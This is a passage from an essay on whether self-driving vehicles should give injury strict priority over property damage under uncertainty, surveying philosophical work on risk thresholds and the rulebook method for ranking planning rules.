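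Gaps like this are normal. A planner calculates a chance of collision for every path it considers, and two paths a few centimetres apart almost never get exactly the same figure. Every turn, change of speed and extra minute on the road shifts somebody's risk a little. Under a rule of "injury first, then cost", cost matters only when the injury risks are exactly tied, so it almost never affects the choice.

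The difference in injury risk between the manoeuvres may not be real. To confirm a difference of one in a billion on top of a 0.1% risk, testers would have to observe each manoeuvre more than ten quadrillion times. No planner's predictions are nearly that accurate, so the van would wreck cars because of noise in its own estimates.

Reserving the priority for grave harms doesn't help much. In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson imagines a government deciding early in the Covid-19 pandemic whether to lock down. It regards a certain number of intensive-care patients as a catastrophe that no economic gain could justify risking. All its health advisers agree that staying open would lead to at most one patient fewer than that number, and ministers are about to conclude that the gain is worth it. Then another adviser, whom nobody trusts, predicts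 exactly the catastrophic number. The rule now forbids staying open, whatever the gain, because of a small chance of one more patient. Stefánsson argues that if the government makes the threshold vague instead, it may choose A over B, B over C and C over A, or find every option forbidden. A van that gave strict priority only to preventing serious injuries would have the same problem whenever one manoeuvre was a billionth more likely than another to turn a minor injury into a serious one.

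### Huemer's three options

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) asked what believers in a strict priority should do when an action might violate it but is not certain to. He considered three answers and thought all of them were bad.

Designers could apply the priority at any probability of injury above zero, but almost any action has some chance of almost any result. Someone who gave promises absolute weight might do nothing at all, because any action might break a promise they had forgotten making. Courts that gave absolute weight to sparing the innocent could never punish anybody, since no conviction is beyond all possible doubt. Under the same rule, a van would swerve to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of injuring someone, even if swerving damaged property.

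Designers could apply the priority only when injury is certain. This avoids absurd consequences, but the priority would rarely apply, because almost nothing is certain in advance. Avoiding a large enough repair bill would justify braking whether the chance of injuring someone by braking was 2% or 99%.

Strict priority could instead apply only above a threshold of probability between zero and certainty. Huemer objects that this breaks a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If it is all right to do A whether or not you do B, and all right to do B whether or not you do A, then it is all right to do both. Suppose Susan can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but it explodes if she cuts both. This is not a counterexample, because cutting the red wire is all right only if she doesn't cut the blue one. But when two risks are unrelated, each can be just below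 the threshold, and so permitted for a good enough reason, while the two together are above it and forbidden.

The same thing happens in reverse when the priority requires people to bring something about. Huemer describes a donor who thinks great art outranks any amount of poverty relief and could support two artists, each with a slightly-below-threshold chance of producing a masterpiece. The donor is obliged to support both, even though supporting either one alone would be a mistake. A van maker choosing sensors could face the same situation. If two sensors would each cut the chance of an injury by slightly less than the threshold, the maker may reject either one as too expensive, yet must buy both together at any price.

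An absolute ban that covers only intentional harm wouldn't help with vehicles. Nobody programs a van to aim at a cyclist, so the ban would never affect what the van does. People can usually tell whether they are breaking such a ban, but Huemer argues that somebody who harms a person on purpose may still be unsure whether that person is innocent, so the question of how sure to be remains.

Huemer's own solution is to replace infinite weight with finite weight. If a certain violation has a finite weight $W$, a violation with probability $p$ has weight $pW$, and the paradoxes disappear. The violation is then weighed against other considerations, although $W$ can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it. Huemer doubts that any evidence supports absolute priority rather than a very large finite weight.

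### How permitted risks add up

The best-known example of accumulation comes from a 2006 paper by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith. Tarsney retells it in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on different paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot that skier. You believe you ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims, but must never kill someone who endangers them innocently. You can't tell whether either skier is a deliberate attacker.

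Suppose the threshold is 10% and each of two skiers has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. Considered separately, you ought to shoot each one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is $1 - 0.91^2$, or about 17%, so you must not shoot both.

Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, proves that choosing a better threshold won't help. Suppose a theory forbids acts whose own riskiness exceeds a fixed limit, whether on probability, expected harm or variance. If it permits some risks and forbids others, people can combine permitted acts until together they match a forbidden one. The theory then gives different verdicts on the same conduct, depending on whether it is described as one act or many. It also gives no useful guidance when every option exceeds the limit, because it ignores how the options compare. A van with a 0.05% threshold needed a separate fallback rule for this reason.

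For a fleet of vehicles, accumulation is a practical problem. Suppose designers treat any injury risk below one in a million as negligible, and the fleet makes a billion decisions a year. That takes only 10,000 vans making about 330 decisions each per working day. If every decision comes close to the limit, the expected number of injuries is

$$10^9 \times 10^{-6} = 1{,}000 \text{ a year.}$$

Each risk is permitted even if it saves only one cent. If each does save one cent, the company saves 10 million euros a year and causes 1,000 injuries. That is 10,000 euros per injury, less than half the official British value of a slight injury. Adding a threshold to make strict priority workable can therefore give injuries less weight than ordinary cost-benefit analysis does.

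The result also depends on what counts as a decision. A planner that picks a path ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so a threshold of one in a million per decision would allow an injury about every 28 hours of driving. If the planner runs half as often, the same threshold allows half as many injuries, even if the van drives the same way.

### A limit for the whole fleet

A regulator could instead limit the total, for example to ten expected injuries a year, but someone would then have to divide those ten injuries among a billion decisions.

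Dividing the allowed injury risk equally gives each decision a share of one in 100 million. When a cyclist falls in front of the van, even swerving carries 100,000 times that risk, while crossing an empty depot uses almost none of the share.

The fleet could instead use up its allowance as situations arise. If the allowance runs out in October, the vans must stop or revert to strict priority, and a cyclist who falls in November gets better protection than one who fell in March. Huemer makes the same objection about criminal trials. If every conviction counts towards one total, juries must demand more and more certainty as other juries convict. Even if juries convicted only when the chance of innocence was a thousandth of the threshold, the combined risk would exceed the threshold over millions of trials. If each jury has its own allowance, a jury that has already convicted somebody with a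 4% chance of being innocent needs 99% certainty, while another may convict at 95%. Separate allowances for vehicle companies would make even less sense, because a company could double its allowance by splitting in two.

A limit per hour or per kilometre avoids that, but it lets total injuries grow with traffic. It still does not determine which decisions should be allowed to carry the risk.

The cheapest way to divide a limit on total risk is to allow more risk in the decisions where it saves the most money. Suppose one kind of decision saves 1 euro for each extra one-in-a-million risk of injury, and another saves 5 euros. Moving a millionth of risk from the first kind to the second saves 4 euros without changing the expected number of injuries. The company can keep making such swaps until every remaining risk saves at least as much per expected injury as any risk it has turned down. It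 is then using a single exchange rate between money and injuries throughout the fleet. A limit on total risk therefore solves the problem of accumulation, but a company that divides the limit efficiently is still weighing injuries against money. The regulator sets the number of injuries, and the exchange rate follows from it. One advantage of this approach is that the public can understand and check a number of injuries much more easily than a price.

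Another possibility is to limit the risk to each person. A thousand injuries spread over a city of ten million is only one in 10,000 each, and Huemer grants that this version copes better with courts, where the system is almost certain to punish some innocent people but no one person runs much risk. He then imagines a soldier in a just war with a limit of 10% per innocent person. The soldier can end the war in any of three ways, each of which would save many times more lives than it cost:

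- shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian;
- bomb a building with 500 people in it, who have a 10% chance of all being innocent and are otherwise all combatants;
- destroy one of ten cities, chosen at random, each with a million innocent inhabitants.

Only shooting the brother breaks the limit. The rule therefore ranks an act that is certain to kill a million people above one that will probably kill no innocent person. A fleet with a limit per person would have a milder form of the same fault. It would cause a thousand certain injuries, with the risk spread evenly across a city, rather than expose one school crossing guard to a risk slightly above the limit.

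In *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), Stefánsson and Lundgren restate the general dilemma that a threshold for negligible risk has to apply either to each decision or to all of them together, and causes problems either way. They had concluded in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) that applying such a threshold either means ignoring things people plainly shouldn't ignore, such as somebody's certain death, or requires more information than ordinary people have. A fleet operator is better placed than most because it can count its own vans' decisions, though it can't count the risks that other companies impose on the same street. Aven and Seif have replied that the principle is still useful for handling risk in practice.

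### The case for ignoring very small risks

There is a moral argument for ignoring some risks altogether. Martin Smith (not the Michael Smith of the skier case) asks us to imagine a friend with a headache coming on. A short drive to the pharmacy would get painkillers, but any drive might kill somebody. If one life outranks any number of headaches, and every chance of a death counts, then the drive is wrong however many friends have headaches, yet most people would make it.

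Smith thinks that treating the drive as a matter of life and death hides the value of relieving the pain, and would do so even for someone with unlimited time to calculate. The usual explanation, that nobody has time to think about everything, therefore misses the point in his view. In another example, from *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, Smith considers a choice between two grocery shops. The route to one passes closer to some diplomatic buildings, which very slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and setting off a nuclear war. The harm is so vast that, even multiplied by that tiny probability, it could outweigh the distance, the prices and everything else that ought to matter. Tiny probabilities of vast harm are therefore a problem for weighing as well as for strict priority.

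I find it hard to believe that a shopper making one trip should think about the envoy. But software repeats its choices a billion times, and the case for ignoring a risk gets weaker with repetition.

### Leaving out improbable outcomes

In *Moral priorities under risk*, Lee-Stronach (2017) builds a decision rule on ignoring small risks. For example, a transport official who ranks public safety above passenger satisfaction might score each outcome separately on the two. For each action, the official leaves out any outcome that is too improbable compared with the action's most likely outcome, then averages the remaining safety scores and satisfaction scores separately. The official compares the average safety scores first, and considers satisfaction only if those are equal. Smith explains that the cut-off for ignoring an outcome can vary with the stakes and the time available to decide.

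Suppose the official ignores any chance of a death below one in a million and is deciding whether to run an extra late train. If the chance of a death is one in 10 million, the official treats running the train and not running it as equally safe, and runs it because passengers want it. If fog raises the chance to one in 100,000, the risk counts, and the official keeps the train in the depot however many people want it. This seems a fair picture of how sensible officials behave.

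Ignoring tiny risks doesn't resolve the van case, though. Both of the van's options carry about a 0.1% chance of injury, which is far too high to ignore, so the calculation keeps both injuries and the difference of one in a billion still decides the choice. The rule drops tiny risks but keeps tiny differences between larger ones. It helps only if someone lists the extra billionth as a separate outcome, such as "injury because a brake hose burst".

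When a rule ignores outcomes below a probability threshold, whether it ignores a risk can depend on how people divide the outcomes. Barrington (2022) illustrates the problem in *Deontological decision theory* with two military commanders, Boris and Doris, who want to test identical missiles. Each missile has a 0.4% chance of going astray and killing civilians, and each commander ignores outcomes with a probability below 0.3%. If Boris's missile went astray, it would hit a building with 100 people in it, so he must not fire. Doris's missile has a 0.2% chance of hitting a building with 99 people in it and a 0.2% chance of hitting one with 101. Both outcomes fall below her threshold, so she may fire. Dividing outcomes finely enough can bring each of them below the threshold, however large the total risk.

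Lee-Stronach compares each outcome's probability with that of the most likely outcome, which prevents people from ignoring every outcome at once. But Barrington points out that dividing the most likely outcome into smaller ones can then make a risk count that was previously ignored. Suppose an action is safe with a probability of 99.8% and kills someone with a probability of 0.2%, and the cut-off is 0.3% of the most likely outcome's probability. The death is below the cut-off, so it is ignored. If we divide the safe outcome into two equally likely ones, such as "parcel arrives before noon" and "parcel arrives after noon", the most likely outcome has a probability of only 49.9%. The death's probability is about 0.4% of that, so the action becomes forbidden.

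Ignoring improbable outcomes also discards information about them. In another of Barrington's cases, a doctor ignores risks below one in 500,000. One vaccine dose has a one in 100 million chance of killing the patient. A second dose, which the doctor mixed a chemical into for fun, has a one in a million chance, a hundred times higher. Both risks are below the threshold, so under the rule the doses are equally good. By the same reasoning, someone who ignores the chance of hitting a pedestrian on the way to work should be just as willing to drive a car that would set off the world's nuclear weapons if it hit one.

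### Abnormal risks instead of improbable ones

Smith suggests ignoring a risk when its occurrence would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a good deal of explanation, and not just because it is improbable. This blocks the trick with divided outcomes.

On Smith's view, you may ignore the risk of killing someone on the drive to the pharmacy, but never the risk of killing your friend with a random pill from a pile of 10 million identical ones, where one is poisoned and the rest cure headaches. The chance of a death might be the same in both cases. But if a sober driver in a sound car kills somebody on a short trip, there must be an explanation, such as failed brakes or someone running into the road. If you happen to pick the poisoned pill, there's no such explanation, since you had to pick one of the pills.

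The formal version gives each outcome a degree of abnormality, starting from 0 for the most normal. For any two outcomes $X$ and $Y$,

$$ab(X \text{ or } Y) = \min\{ab(X),\, ab(Y)\}$$

because explaining that one or the other happened takes only as much as explaining the easier one. Probabilities shrink when someone divides an outcome into parts, but at least one of the parts is always exactly as normal as the whole. Doris therefore can't get rid of a normal risk by listing two buildings. After setting aside the outcomes that are too abnormal, the decision maker recalculates the probabilities of those that remain and applies strict priority to them as usual. The verdict can still change when someone describes the outcomes in more detail, but Smith proves that beyond a certain level of detail it no longer does.

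This approach handles the difference between emergencies and everyday driving fairly well. If a cyclist is lying in the road, an injury would need no special explanation, so the van has to count it. On a clear street at 30 km/h, an injury would need one, so the van may keep moving. The approach doesn't settle the one-in-a-billion variant, because the injuries in that case would need no special explanation and the tiny difference between them remains.

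Lundgren and Stefánsson have raised three objections to the proposal, which Smith sets out and answers in his reply.

Their formal objection is that ignoring abnormal situations permits plainly worse choices. Suppose two actions are equally good in every normal situation, but one is worse in some abnormal situation. Anyone who ignores the abnormal situation may pick the worse action. Smith could accept this, but he also suggests breaking such ties with the full calculation, which includes abnormal situations. A van would then choose the safer of two equally cheap manoeuvres even if they differed only in the risk of a freak accident.

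They also object that the proposal lets people ignore risks that are easy to deal with. Diabetes and an underactive thyroid are abnormal conditions with good treatments, and early Lyme disease may have no symptoms. Smith answers that abnormality depends on the evidence. Once someone has found a tick bite, Lyme disease would need much less explanation. Without a bite or any symptoms, he thinks a person booking a holiday is allowed to ignore the risk.

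The remaining objection is that some unlikely possibilities are too severe to ignore, such as building materials giving off dangerous amounts of radon, a radioactive gas. Smith replies that a high radon reading wouldn't be hard to explain just because the average is low, but it would be if thorough tests had already found nothing. He accepts that his theory sometimes lets people ignore very severe possibilities, and thinks the cases of the envoy and the nuclear war show that it should.

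These are good replies for one person making one decision, but a fleet is a harder case. By the formula above, "one of these billion trips will injure someone" is only as normal as the most normal of the individual injuries. If each injury is abnormal enough to ignore, then all of them together can be ignored, even when the expected number is 1,000 and an injury is practically certain. Smith admits that his theory can classify a highly probable outcome as negligible, which he calls troubling. He suggests a stricter limit when the stakes are high. He also notes that people may always choose to count a risk they are entitled to ignore, but a manufacturer that saves money by ignoring a risk is unlikely to count it.

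### Putting a ceiling on material loss

A 2019 paper by Seth Lazar and Lee-Stronach takes a different approach, which doesn't ignore any risks. It puts a ceiling on the total badness of lesser losses. Each additional loss adds less than the one before, and the total never reaches the badness of the graver harm. This lets an injury that is certain to happen outrank any material loss without breaking the continuity axiom. Smith illustrates this with headaches. One headache has a badness of 1, two have 1½, three have 1¾, and so on towards 2, the badness of a death. No number of headaches is then worse than a certain death.

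For the van, let the badness of all possible material loss stay below a ceiling $M$, and let an injury have badness $D$, which is larger. An extra chance $p$ of injury adds $pD$. Material loss can never outweigh it if $pD \geq M$, that is, if

$$p \geq \frac{M}{D}.$$

With the earlier figures of 1 for the ceiling and 10 for the injury, no repair bill could justify an extra 10% chance of injury. Below 10%, a large enough bill could. The extra one-in-a-billion chance of injury adds almost nothing, so 30,000 euros of damage easily outweighs it, and the van brakes. This approach doesn't require anyone to divide up outcomes, and its verdict changes smoothly with probability instead of jumping at a threshold. It deals with the missing ties better than the other defences of priority under risk.

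The drawback is that the weight of a person's loss depends on how many others have lost something. In the headache series, the tenth sufferer counts for 1/512 as much as the first, only because they came tenth. Designers would also have to decide when the count restarts. If it runs for a year, a shopkeeper whose window a van breaks in December matters far less than one who lost a window in January. If it restarts with each decision, the fleet's losses never get near the ceiling, and in ordinary traffic the rule works much like weighing at a fixed rate.

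Lee-Stronach defends the approach by arguing that the value of a benefit can depend on how someone brings it about. His example is a society that secures its happiness by torturing a child. He thinks the happiness loses some or all of its moral value because of how the society obtained it, an idea he traces to Kant. If it loses all its value, the result is ordinary strict priority, and he acknowledges that the slightest prospect of doing right then outweighs any certain benefit. If it loses only part, the result is a ceiling. The argument is plausible for torture, but it's much less obvious that an undamaged car is worth less to its owner because a van took a small risk with a cyclist.

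### A threshold from stochastic dominance

Critics often complain that any particular threshold is arbitrary. Tarsney tries to derive one from a principle that hardly anyone disputes, that we shouldn't choose an option if another stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. For example, suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The tails ticket pays nothing if the coin lands heads, but nobody has a reason to prefer the heads ticket, because the tails ticket has the same chance of paying at least $1 and a better chance of paying $2.

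Tarsney applies this to somebody with tickets for a big game who may have promised to help a friend paint her house that afternoon. He ranks keeping an absolute duty above every ordinary outcome and breaking one below every ordinary outcome. The same method works for a simplified van, in which braking injures the cyclist with probability $p$ and swerving never does:

| Result at least as good as | Swerving | Braking |
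|---|---|---|
| The van injures the cyclist | 100% | 100% |
| No injury to prevent, 30,000 euros of damage | 100% | $1 - p$ |
| No injury to prevent, no damage | $p$ | $1 - p$ |
| The van prevents an injury | $p$ | 0% |

Swerving dominates if its figure is at least as high as braking's in every row. The third row sets the threshold at one half, because it requires $p$ to be at least $1 - p$. The threshold can be lower when the other benefits are uncertain too. For example, if there is a one in three chance that the home team will lose and spoil the afternoon, the threshold for skipping the game falls to 0.4.

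A threshold of one half is extremely lax. It would let the van brake to save some paintwork even if braking had a 49% chance of injuring someone, and Tarsney agrees that no judge should accept a 49% chance that the defendant is innocent. He presents one half as a minimum and says that believers in strict priority can add further rules of caution. But those rules would need their own justification, and the complaint about arbitrariness would return.

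The derivation also relies on the table's last row, which ranks preventing an injury above there being no injury to prevent. That ranking makes sense as a measure of how strong the reasons for an action are, which is how Tarsney uses it. It is odd as a measure of how well things turn out, because nobody thinks it better for a cyclist to fall and be missed by a van than not to fall at all. If a prevented injury counts simply as no injury with 30,000 euros of damage, swerving dominates only when $p$ is 100%, and the priority again applies only at certainty. Tarsney says that greater uncertainty about everything else at stake can remove the need for this ranking and bring the threshold as close to zero as you like. The threshold then also depends on the cost of caution and the seriousness of the harm, so the priority starts to resemble weighing injury against material loss.

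Tarsney responds to the problem of accumulation by judging each choice separately. If you may shoot one skier and may shoot the other, you may shoot both, and the combined risk is irrelevant. Jackson and Smith had asked about a marksman who could hit both skiers with a single bullet. Tarsney replies that this marksman is still making two choices and carrying them out with one movement. But if the only possible shot would go through both skiers, there is only one choice, and it is forbidden because its risk is above the threshold. So you may shoot both with one bullet only if you could also have used two, which Tarsney concedes is very counterintuitive.

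Tarsney thinks every absolute rule has to draw an odd line somewhere. Suppose someone may take a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. Then a thousand people may each do so. One person may also take all thousand risks, whether one at a time, all at once by pressing a thousand buttons, or by pressing a master button that works all the others. Removing the separate buttons and keeping only the master button seems to make no difference. The argument then needs only a small further step to permit killing ten known people for certain to save 10,000. Tarsney would reject the step that removes the separate buttons.

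A van manufacturer approves one version of the software rather than making a billion separate decisions, and once the vans are on the road, somebody will almost certainly get hurt. Tarsney treats choices as separate when a person can control their results separately. A designer can write different instructions for different kinds of street, but not for each cyclist a van will meet. A software release therefore looks very much like a single choice that imposes all the risks together, with no option to choose them individually. In that case, the threshold would forbid the release.

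### Removing actions instead of outcomes

Barrington would keep the threshold but use it to rule out actions rather than to ignore improbable outcomes. The decision maker removes every action whose total risk of violating a duty is too high, then picks the remaining action with the best expected value, counting all outcomes. The risks from Doris's two buildings now add up to 0.4%, so she may not fire either. Both vaccine doses are permitted, but the decision maker rejects the pink one because its extra risk still lowers its expected value.

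The Munich planner works in much the same way. It discards trajectories whose risk is too high, then weighs risk together with comfort and travel time. In the one-in-a-billion variant with a 1% threshold, both manoeuvres pass, and the van brakes at any realistic exchange rate. Below the threshold, however, injury no longer has strict priority over cost, so the designers need an exchange rate. They also need a separate limit for the fleet, because removing actions one decision at a time does not stop the permitted risks from adding up.

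## Writing the priority as a formal rule

Designers have to write whichever version of the priority they choose in a form that software can calculate. One way is a rulebook, a ranked set of rules for scoring outcomes. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, a company owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

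### Rules as violation scores

A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score. An outcome that fully complies scores zero, and a higher score means a worse violation. Outcomes include the movements of everyone on the road, so a score can depend on what the cyclist does as well as what the van does.

The choice of score matters most when a vehicle has to break the rule. Suppose the score is 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise. Once a car has exceeded the limit, slowing down doesn't improve its score. Censi and colleagues prefer to score the time spent above the limit, or that time multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Energy is an imperfect measure of injury, but with this score a car that can't avoid hitting a pedestrian will still brake.

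Engineers often divide a vehicle's goals into hard constraints, which it must satisfy, and soft ones, which it may trade off. Tichakorn Wongpiromsarn, a computer scientist who helped develop rulebooks, explains in Iowa State University's *For autonomous robots, not all rules are equal* that this method fails when every option breaks a hard constraint. The software can then only report that the problem has no solution, although the vehicle still has to do something. A rulebook instead ranks outcomes as better or worse without forbidding any.

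### Comparing two outcomes

Let $r(x)$ be the score of outcome $x$ on rule $r$, and let $r' > r$ mean that rule $r'$ ranks above rule $r$. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if

$$\text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ there is some } r' > r \text{ with } r'(x) < r'(y).$$

In words, $x$ is at least as good as $y$ if, wherever $x$ does worse on a rule, it does better on a higher one. If $y$ is not also at least as good as $x$, then $x$ is strictly better.

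A small rulebook for the van example could rank human injury first, then property damage, then delay. The scores are the number of people injured, the damage in euros and the minutes lost. Suppose the van loses one minute if it brakes and misses the cyclist, and two hours if it collides with anything.

| Outcome | People injured | Damage (euros) | Delay (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes and misses the cyclist | 0 | 0 | 1 |
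| Swerves and misses the cyclist | 0 | 30,000 | 120 |
| Brakes and hits the cyclist | 1 | 0 | 120 |
| Swerves and hits the cyclist | 1 | 30,000 | 120 |

The table lists the outcomes from best to worst under this ranking. Swerving and missing the cyclist causes more damage than braking and hitting the cyclist, but it is at least as good because it causes less injury, which ranks higher. Braking and hitting the cyclist is not at least as good as swerving and missing, because it causes more injury and no rule ranks above injury. Swerving and missing is therefore strictly better, however large the damage. Delay decides only between outcomes with equal injury and equal damage, such as two ways of braking that both miss the cyclist.

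When every rule has its own place in the ranking, the result is the lexicographic order, or strict priority. Censi and colleagues also prove that "at least as good as" is transitive for any ranking of the rules, so a rulebook can't rank outcomes in a circle.

### Equal and unranked rules

Designers can rank one rule above another, give two rules equal rank, or leave them unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives staying within the drivable area and following the lane direction as an example of equal rank. It treats the safety of property and the safety of animals as incomparable, whereas the German commission ranked highly developed animals above simple property damage.

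Suppose the van's designers give injury and property equal rank. Braking and hitting the cyclist then does worse on injury, swerving and missing does worse on damage, and no higher rule settles the matter. Neither outcome is at least as good as the other. To get a verdict, the designers can merge the two rules into one with a weighted sum,

$$r_{\text{merged}}(x) = a\,r_{\text{injury}}(x) + b\,r_{\text{property}}(x),$$

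where $a$ and $b$ are positive. The ratio $a/b$ is the exchange rate between injuries and euros. A rulebook can therefore express weighing as easily as strict priority, and adopting the notation doesn't commit anyone to either.

Leaving injury and property unranked would also not settle the choice here, but it differs from ranking them equally. Equal rank means the designer has decided that neither rule takes priority, and it permits a weighted sum, whereas leaving the rules unranked postpones that decision. Censi and colleagues give the example of a car that must pass an obstacle under two rules, one to stay in its lane and the other to keep its distance from the obstacle. If the rules are unranked, the car may squeeze past inside the lane or cross the line to leave more room. In their tests, the car crossed the line when the distance rule ranked first and stayed in its lane when the lane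 rule did.

This allows a legislator to set some priorities and a manufacturer to add others. Three kinds of change preserve every strict preference in the original rulebook:

- ranking two rules that were unranked;
- merging rules of equal rank into one;
- adding a new rule below all the others.

If the law ranks preventing injury above preventing property damage, a van maker can add avoiding delay as the lowest priority, but it can't add protecting the van's expensive sensors as the highest, because that could reverse choices that the legal ranking already determines.

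How much a ranking of rules protects people depends on how the legislator writes the top rule. In the Iowa State article, the mathematician Konstantin Slutsky gives the example of a law whose top priority is to "avoid harming humans or property". If a legislator wrote this as two rules of equal rank, a manufacturer could combine them using any positive weights. It could count an injury as equal to one euro of damage and still comply with the ranking. Rule 7 of the German commission avoids this problem by ranking personal injury above property damage.

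When two equal rules are merged, Censi and colleagues require the merged score to rise whenever either original score rises. A weighted sum meets this condition, but the larger of the two scores does not. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021), in *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, use the larger score in a version of rulebooks that ranks every rule. They first compare the highest-ranked rules that two trajectories break. If these have equal rank, the trajectory with the lower maximum score is better. If the maximum scores are also equal, the comparison moves to lower-ranked rules.

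Comparing trajectories by their maximum score among equally ranked rules could go badly wrong if a designer wrote separate rules for hitting pedestrians and hitting cyclists. Suppose a van has two possible trajectories. One hits a pedestrian with a score of 0.4, and the other hits a pedestrian and a cyclist with a score of 0.4 each. Both have a maximum of 0.4, so the method, taken literally, would then compare damage to property, and the van might hit the second person to save a parked car. Summing the scores would avoid this, as would a single rule that adds up the harm to everyone.

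### The unavoidable-collision test

In 2019, nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for driving in a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups, including rules for rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. They regarded only human safety at the top as settled. All other priorities between groups were open to discussion, so the rank of property was still undecided. They thought that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities on safety and liability after public debate.

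One of their tests shows why liability needs the same attention as injury. A car was travelling at 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) when its planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards it at 1 m/s. The researchers limited braking to 3.5 m/s², so the car couldn't stop in time, and scored each trajectory by the car's expected speed at impact.

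With one rule for all collisions, the planner swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane. The longer path left more room to brake, so the impact was slower. The researchers then split the rule in two and put avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding collisions that someone else had caused. Now the planner stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, because that collision would not be the car's fault, even though the impact was faster.

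With this split, even a trivial collision that is the car's fault ranks as worse than a severe one that isn't. A planner would accept hitting someone at 50 km/h, if the car weren't at fault, to avoid an at-fault bump at 1 km/h. In the van example, a court would probably blame the van for steering into parked cars, but might not blame it for hitting a cyclist who fell in its path. If fault came first, the van would brake instead of steering, leaving the cyclist at higher risk of injury to avoid being at fault for damaged cars. To put injury first, designers need to place fault below it, so that fault decides only between options that are equal on injury.

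People seem to care about responsibility in less serious cases. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit et al., 2026) compared a rulebook with human judgements of driving. In one scenario, pedestrians came close to a car, and the default rulebook favoured an evasive manoeuvre to give them more space. Most participants preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the problem. This supports some role for responsibility in deciding how much space to leave, but it is much weaker evidence for ranking fault above injury.

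### Adding risk and a threshold

The 2019 rulebook ranks finished outcomes, but the van has to choose a manoeuvre before anyone knows whether it will hit the cyclist. The extension that Wongpiromsarn published in March 2026 deals with this by giving every rule a risk measure and a threshold. For a manoeuvre $\tau$, the new score is

$$r_{\text{risk}}(\tau) = \max\{\rho(r_\tau) - \gamma,\; 0\}.$$

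Here $r_\tau$ is the uncertain violation score, $\rho$ is a risk measure that turns its possible values into a single number, and $\gamma$ is the threshold. Only risk above the threshold counts. The rulebook then ranks manoeuvres by these new scores, using the same definition of "at least as good as".

For the van, let the risk be the chance of injuring the cyclist, which is 2% for braking and 0.1% for swerving:

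| Threshold | Braking's score | Swerving's score | Van's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0 | 0 | Brake |
| 1% | 1% | 0 | Swerve |
| 0.05% | 1.95% | 0.05% | Swerve |

A simple acceptable-risk threshold of 0.05% needed a separate fallback because both manoeuvres exceed that limit. The formula has a built-in fallback, which is that the van takes the manoeuvre that exceeds the limit by less.

The formula only partly solves the problem of tiny differences in risk. In the variant where braking is riskier by one in a billion, the van brakes under a 1% threshold. Under a 0.05% threshold, both risks exceed the limit, so the van again hits the parked cars to avoid the extra billionth. Xiao and colleagues had a similar problem when they used their method to judge trajectories after the fact. The method would fail a trajectory if any alternative was even slightly better, so they suggested adding a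 "provisional pass" for closer investigation.

Ignoring small differences in injury risk between options can create cycles. Suppose three manoeuvres carry injury risks of 1%, 2% and 3% and cause damage of 20,000, 10,000 and 0 euros. If the van ignores any difference of one percentage point or less, the 2% manoeuvre beats the 1% one on damage, and the 3% manoeuvre beats the 2% one. But the 1% manoeuvre beats the 3% one on injury, so every option loses to another. Wongpiromsarn's comparison stays transitive because the threshold applies to each manoeuvre's own risk instead of the difference between two manoeuvres.

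A threshold can make a rule much more permissive than its name suggests. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) simulates a car merging between two others on a highway. Its top rule is to avoid collisions, and it measures a violation by how far the outlines of two cars overlap. The risk is the average overlap in the worst 5% of 200 simulated cases, with a threshold of 1.5 centimetres. If just one of the 200 cases ended in a collision, with an overlap of 15 centimetres, the average over the ten worst cases would be exactly 1.5 centimetres, and the merge would score zero, the same as one with no collisions. The figures are for a demonstration, but a regulator who saw only that collision avoidance ranked first might assume that the car allowed no risk of collision.

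### The pedestrian example

Wongpiromsarn's March paper works through a case in which the car's own behaviour changes what other people do. A car is travelling at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, on a two-lane road. A group of pedestrians is walking along the pavement 25 metres ahead. There are four possibilities:

- Nobody enters the road, whatever the car does (98%).
- Someone enters the road whatever the car does, perhaps by tripping (0.1%).
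- Someone crosses if the car slows down at all (0.9%).
- Someone crosses only if the car brakes harder than 3 m/s² (1%).

The car can keep its speed, slow gently at 1 m/s², brake hard at 4.5 m/s², or keep its speed while moving one metre sideways. The violation score for hitting a pedestrian is the square of the impact speed in metres per second.

| Manoeuvre | Chance that someone enters the road | Collision score if so | Expected collision score |
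|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0.225 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 1.75 |
| Brake hard | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Move sideways | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently has nearly eight times the expected collision score of keeping the same speed. It reduces the impact speed only from 54 to about 48 km/h, and the chance that someone steps out rises tenfold because some pedestrians think the car is giving way to them. Hard braking makes people even more likely to step out, but the car stops before it reaches them.

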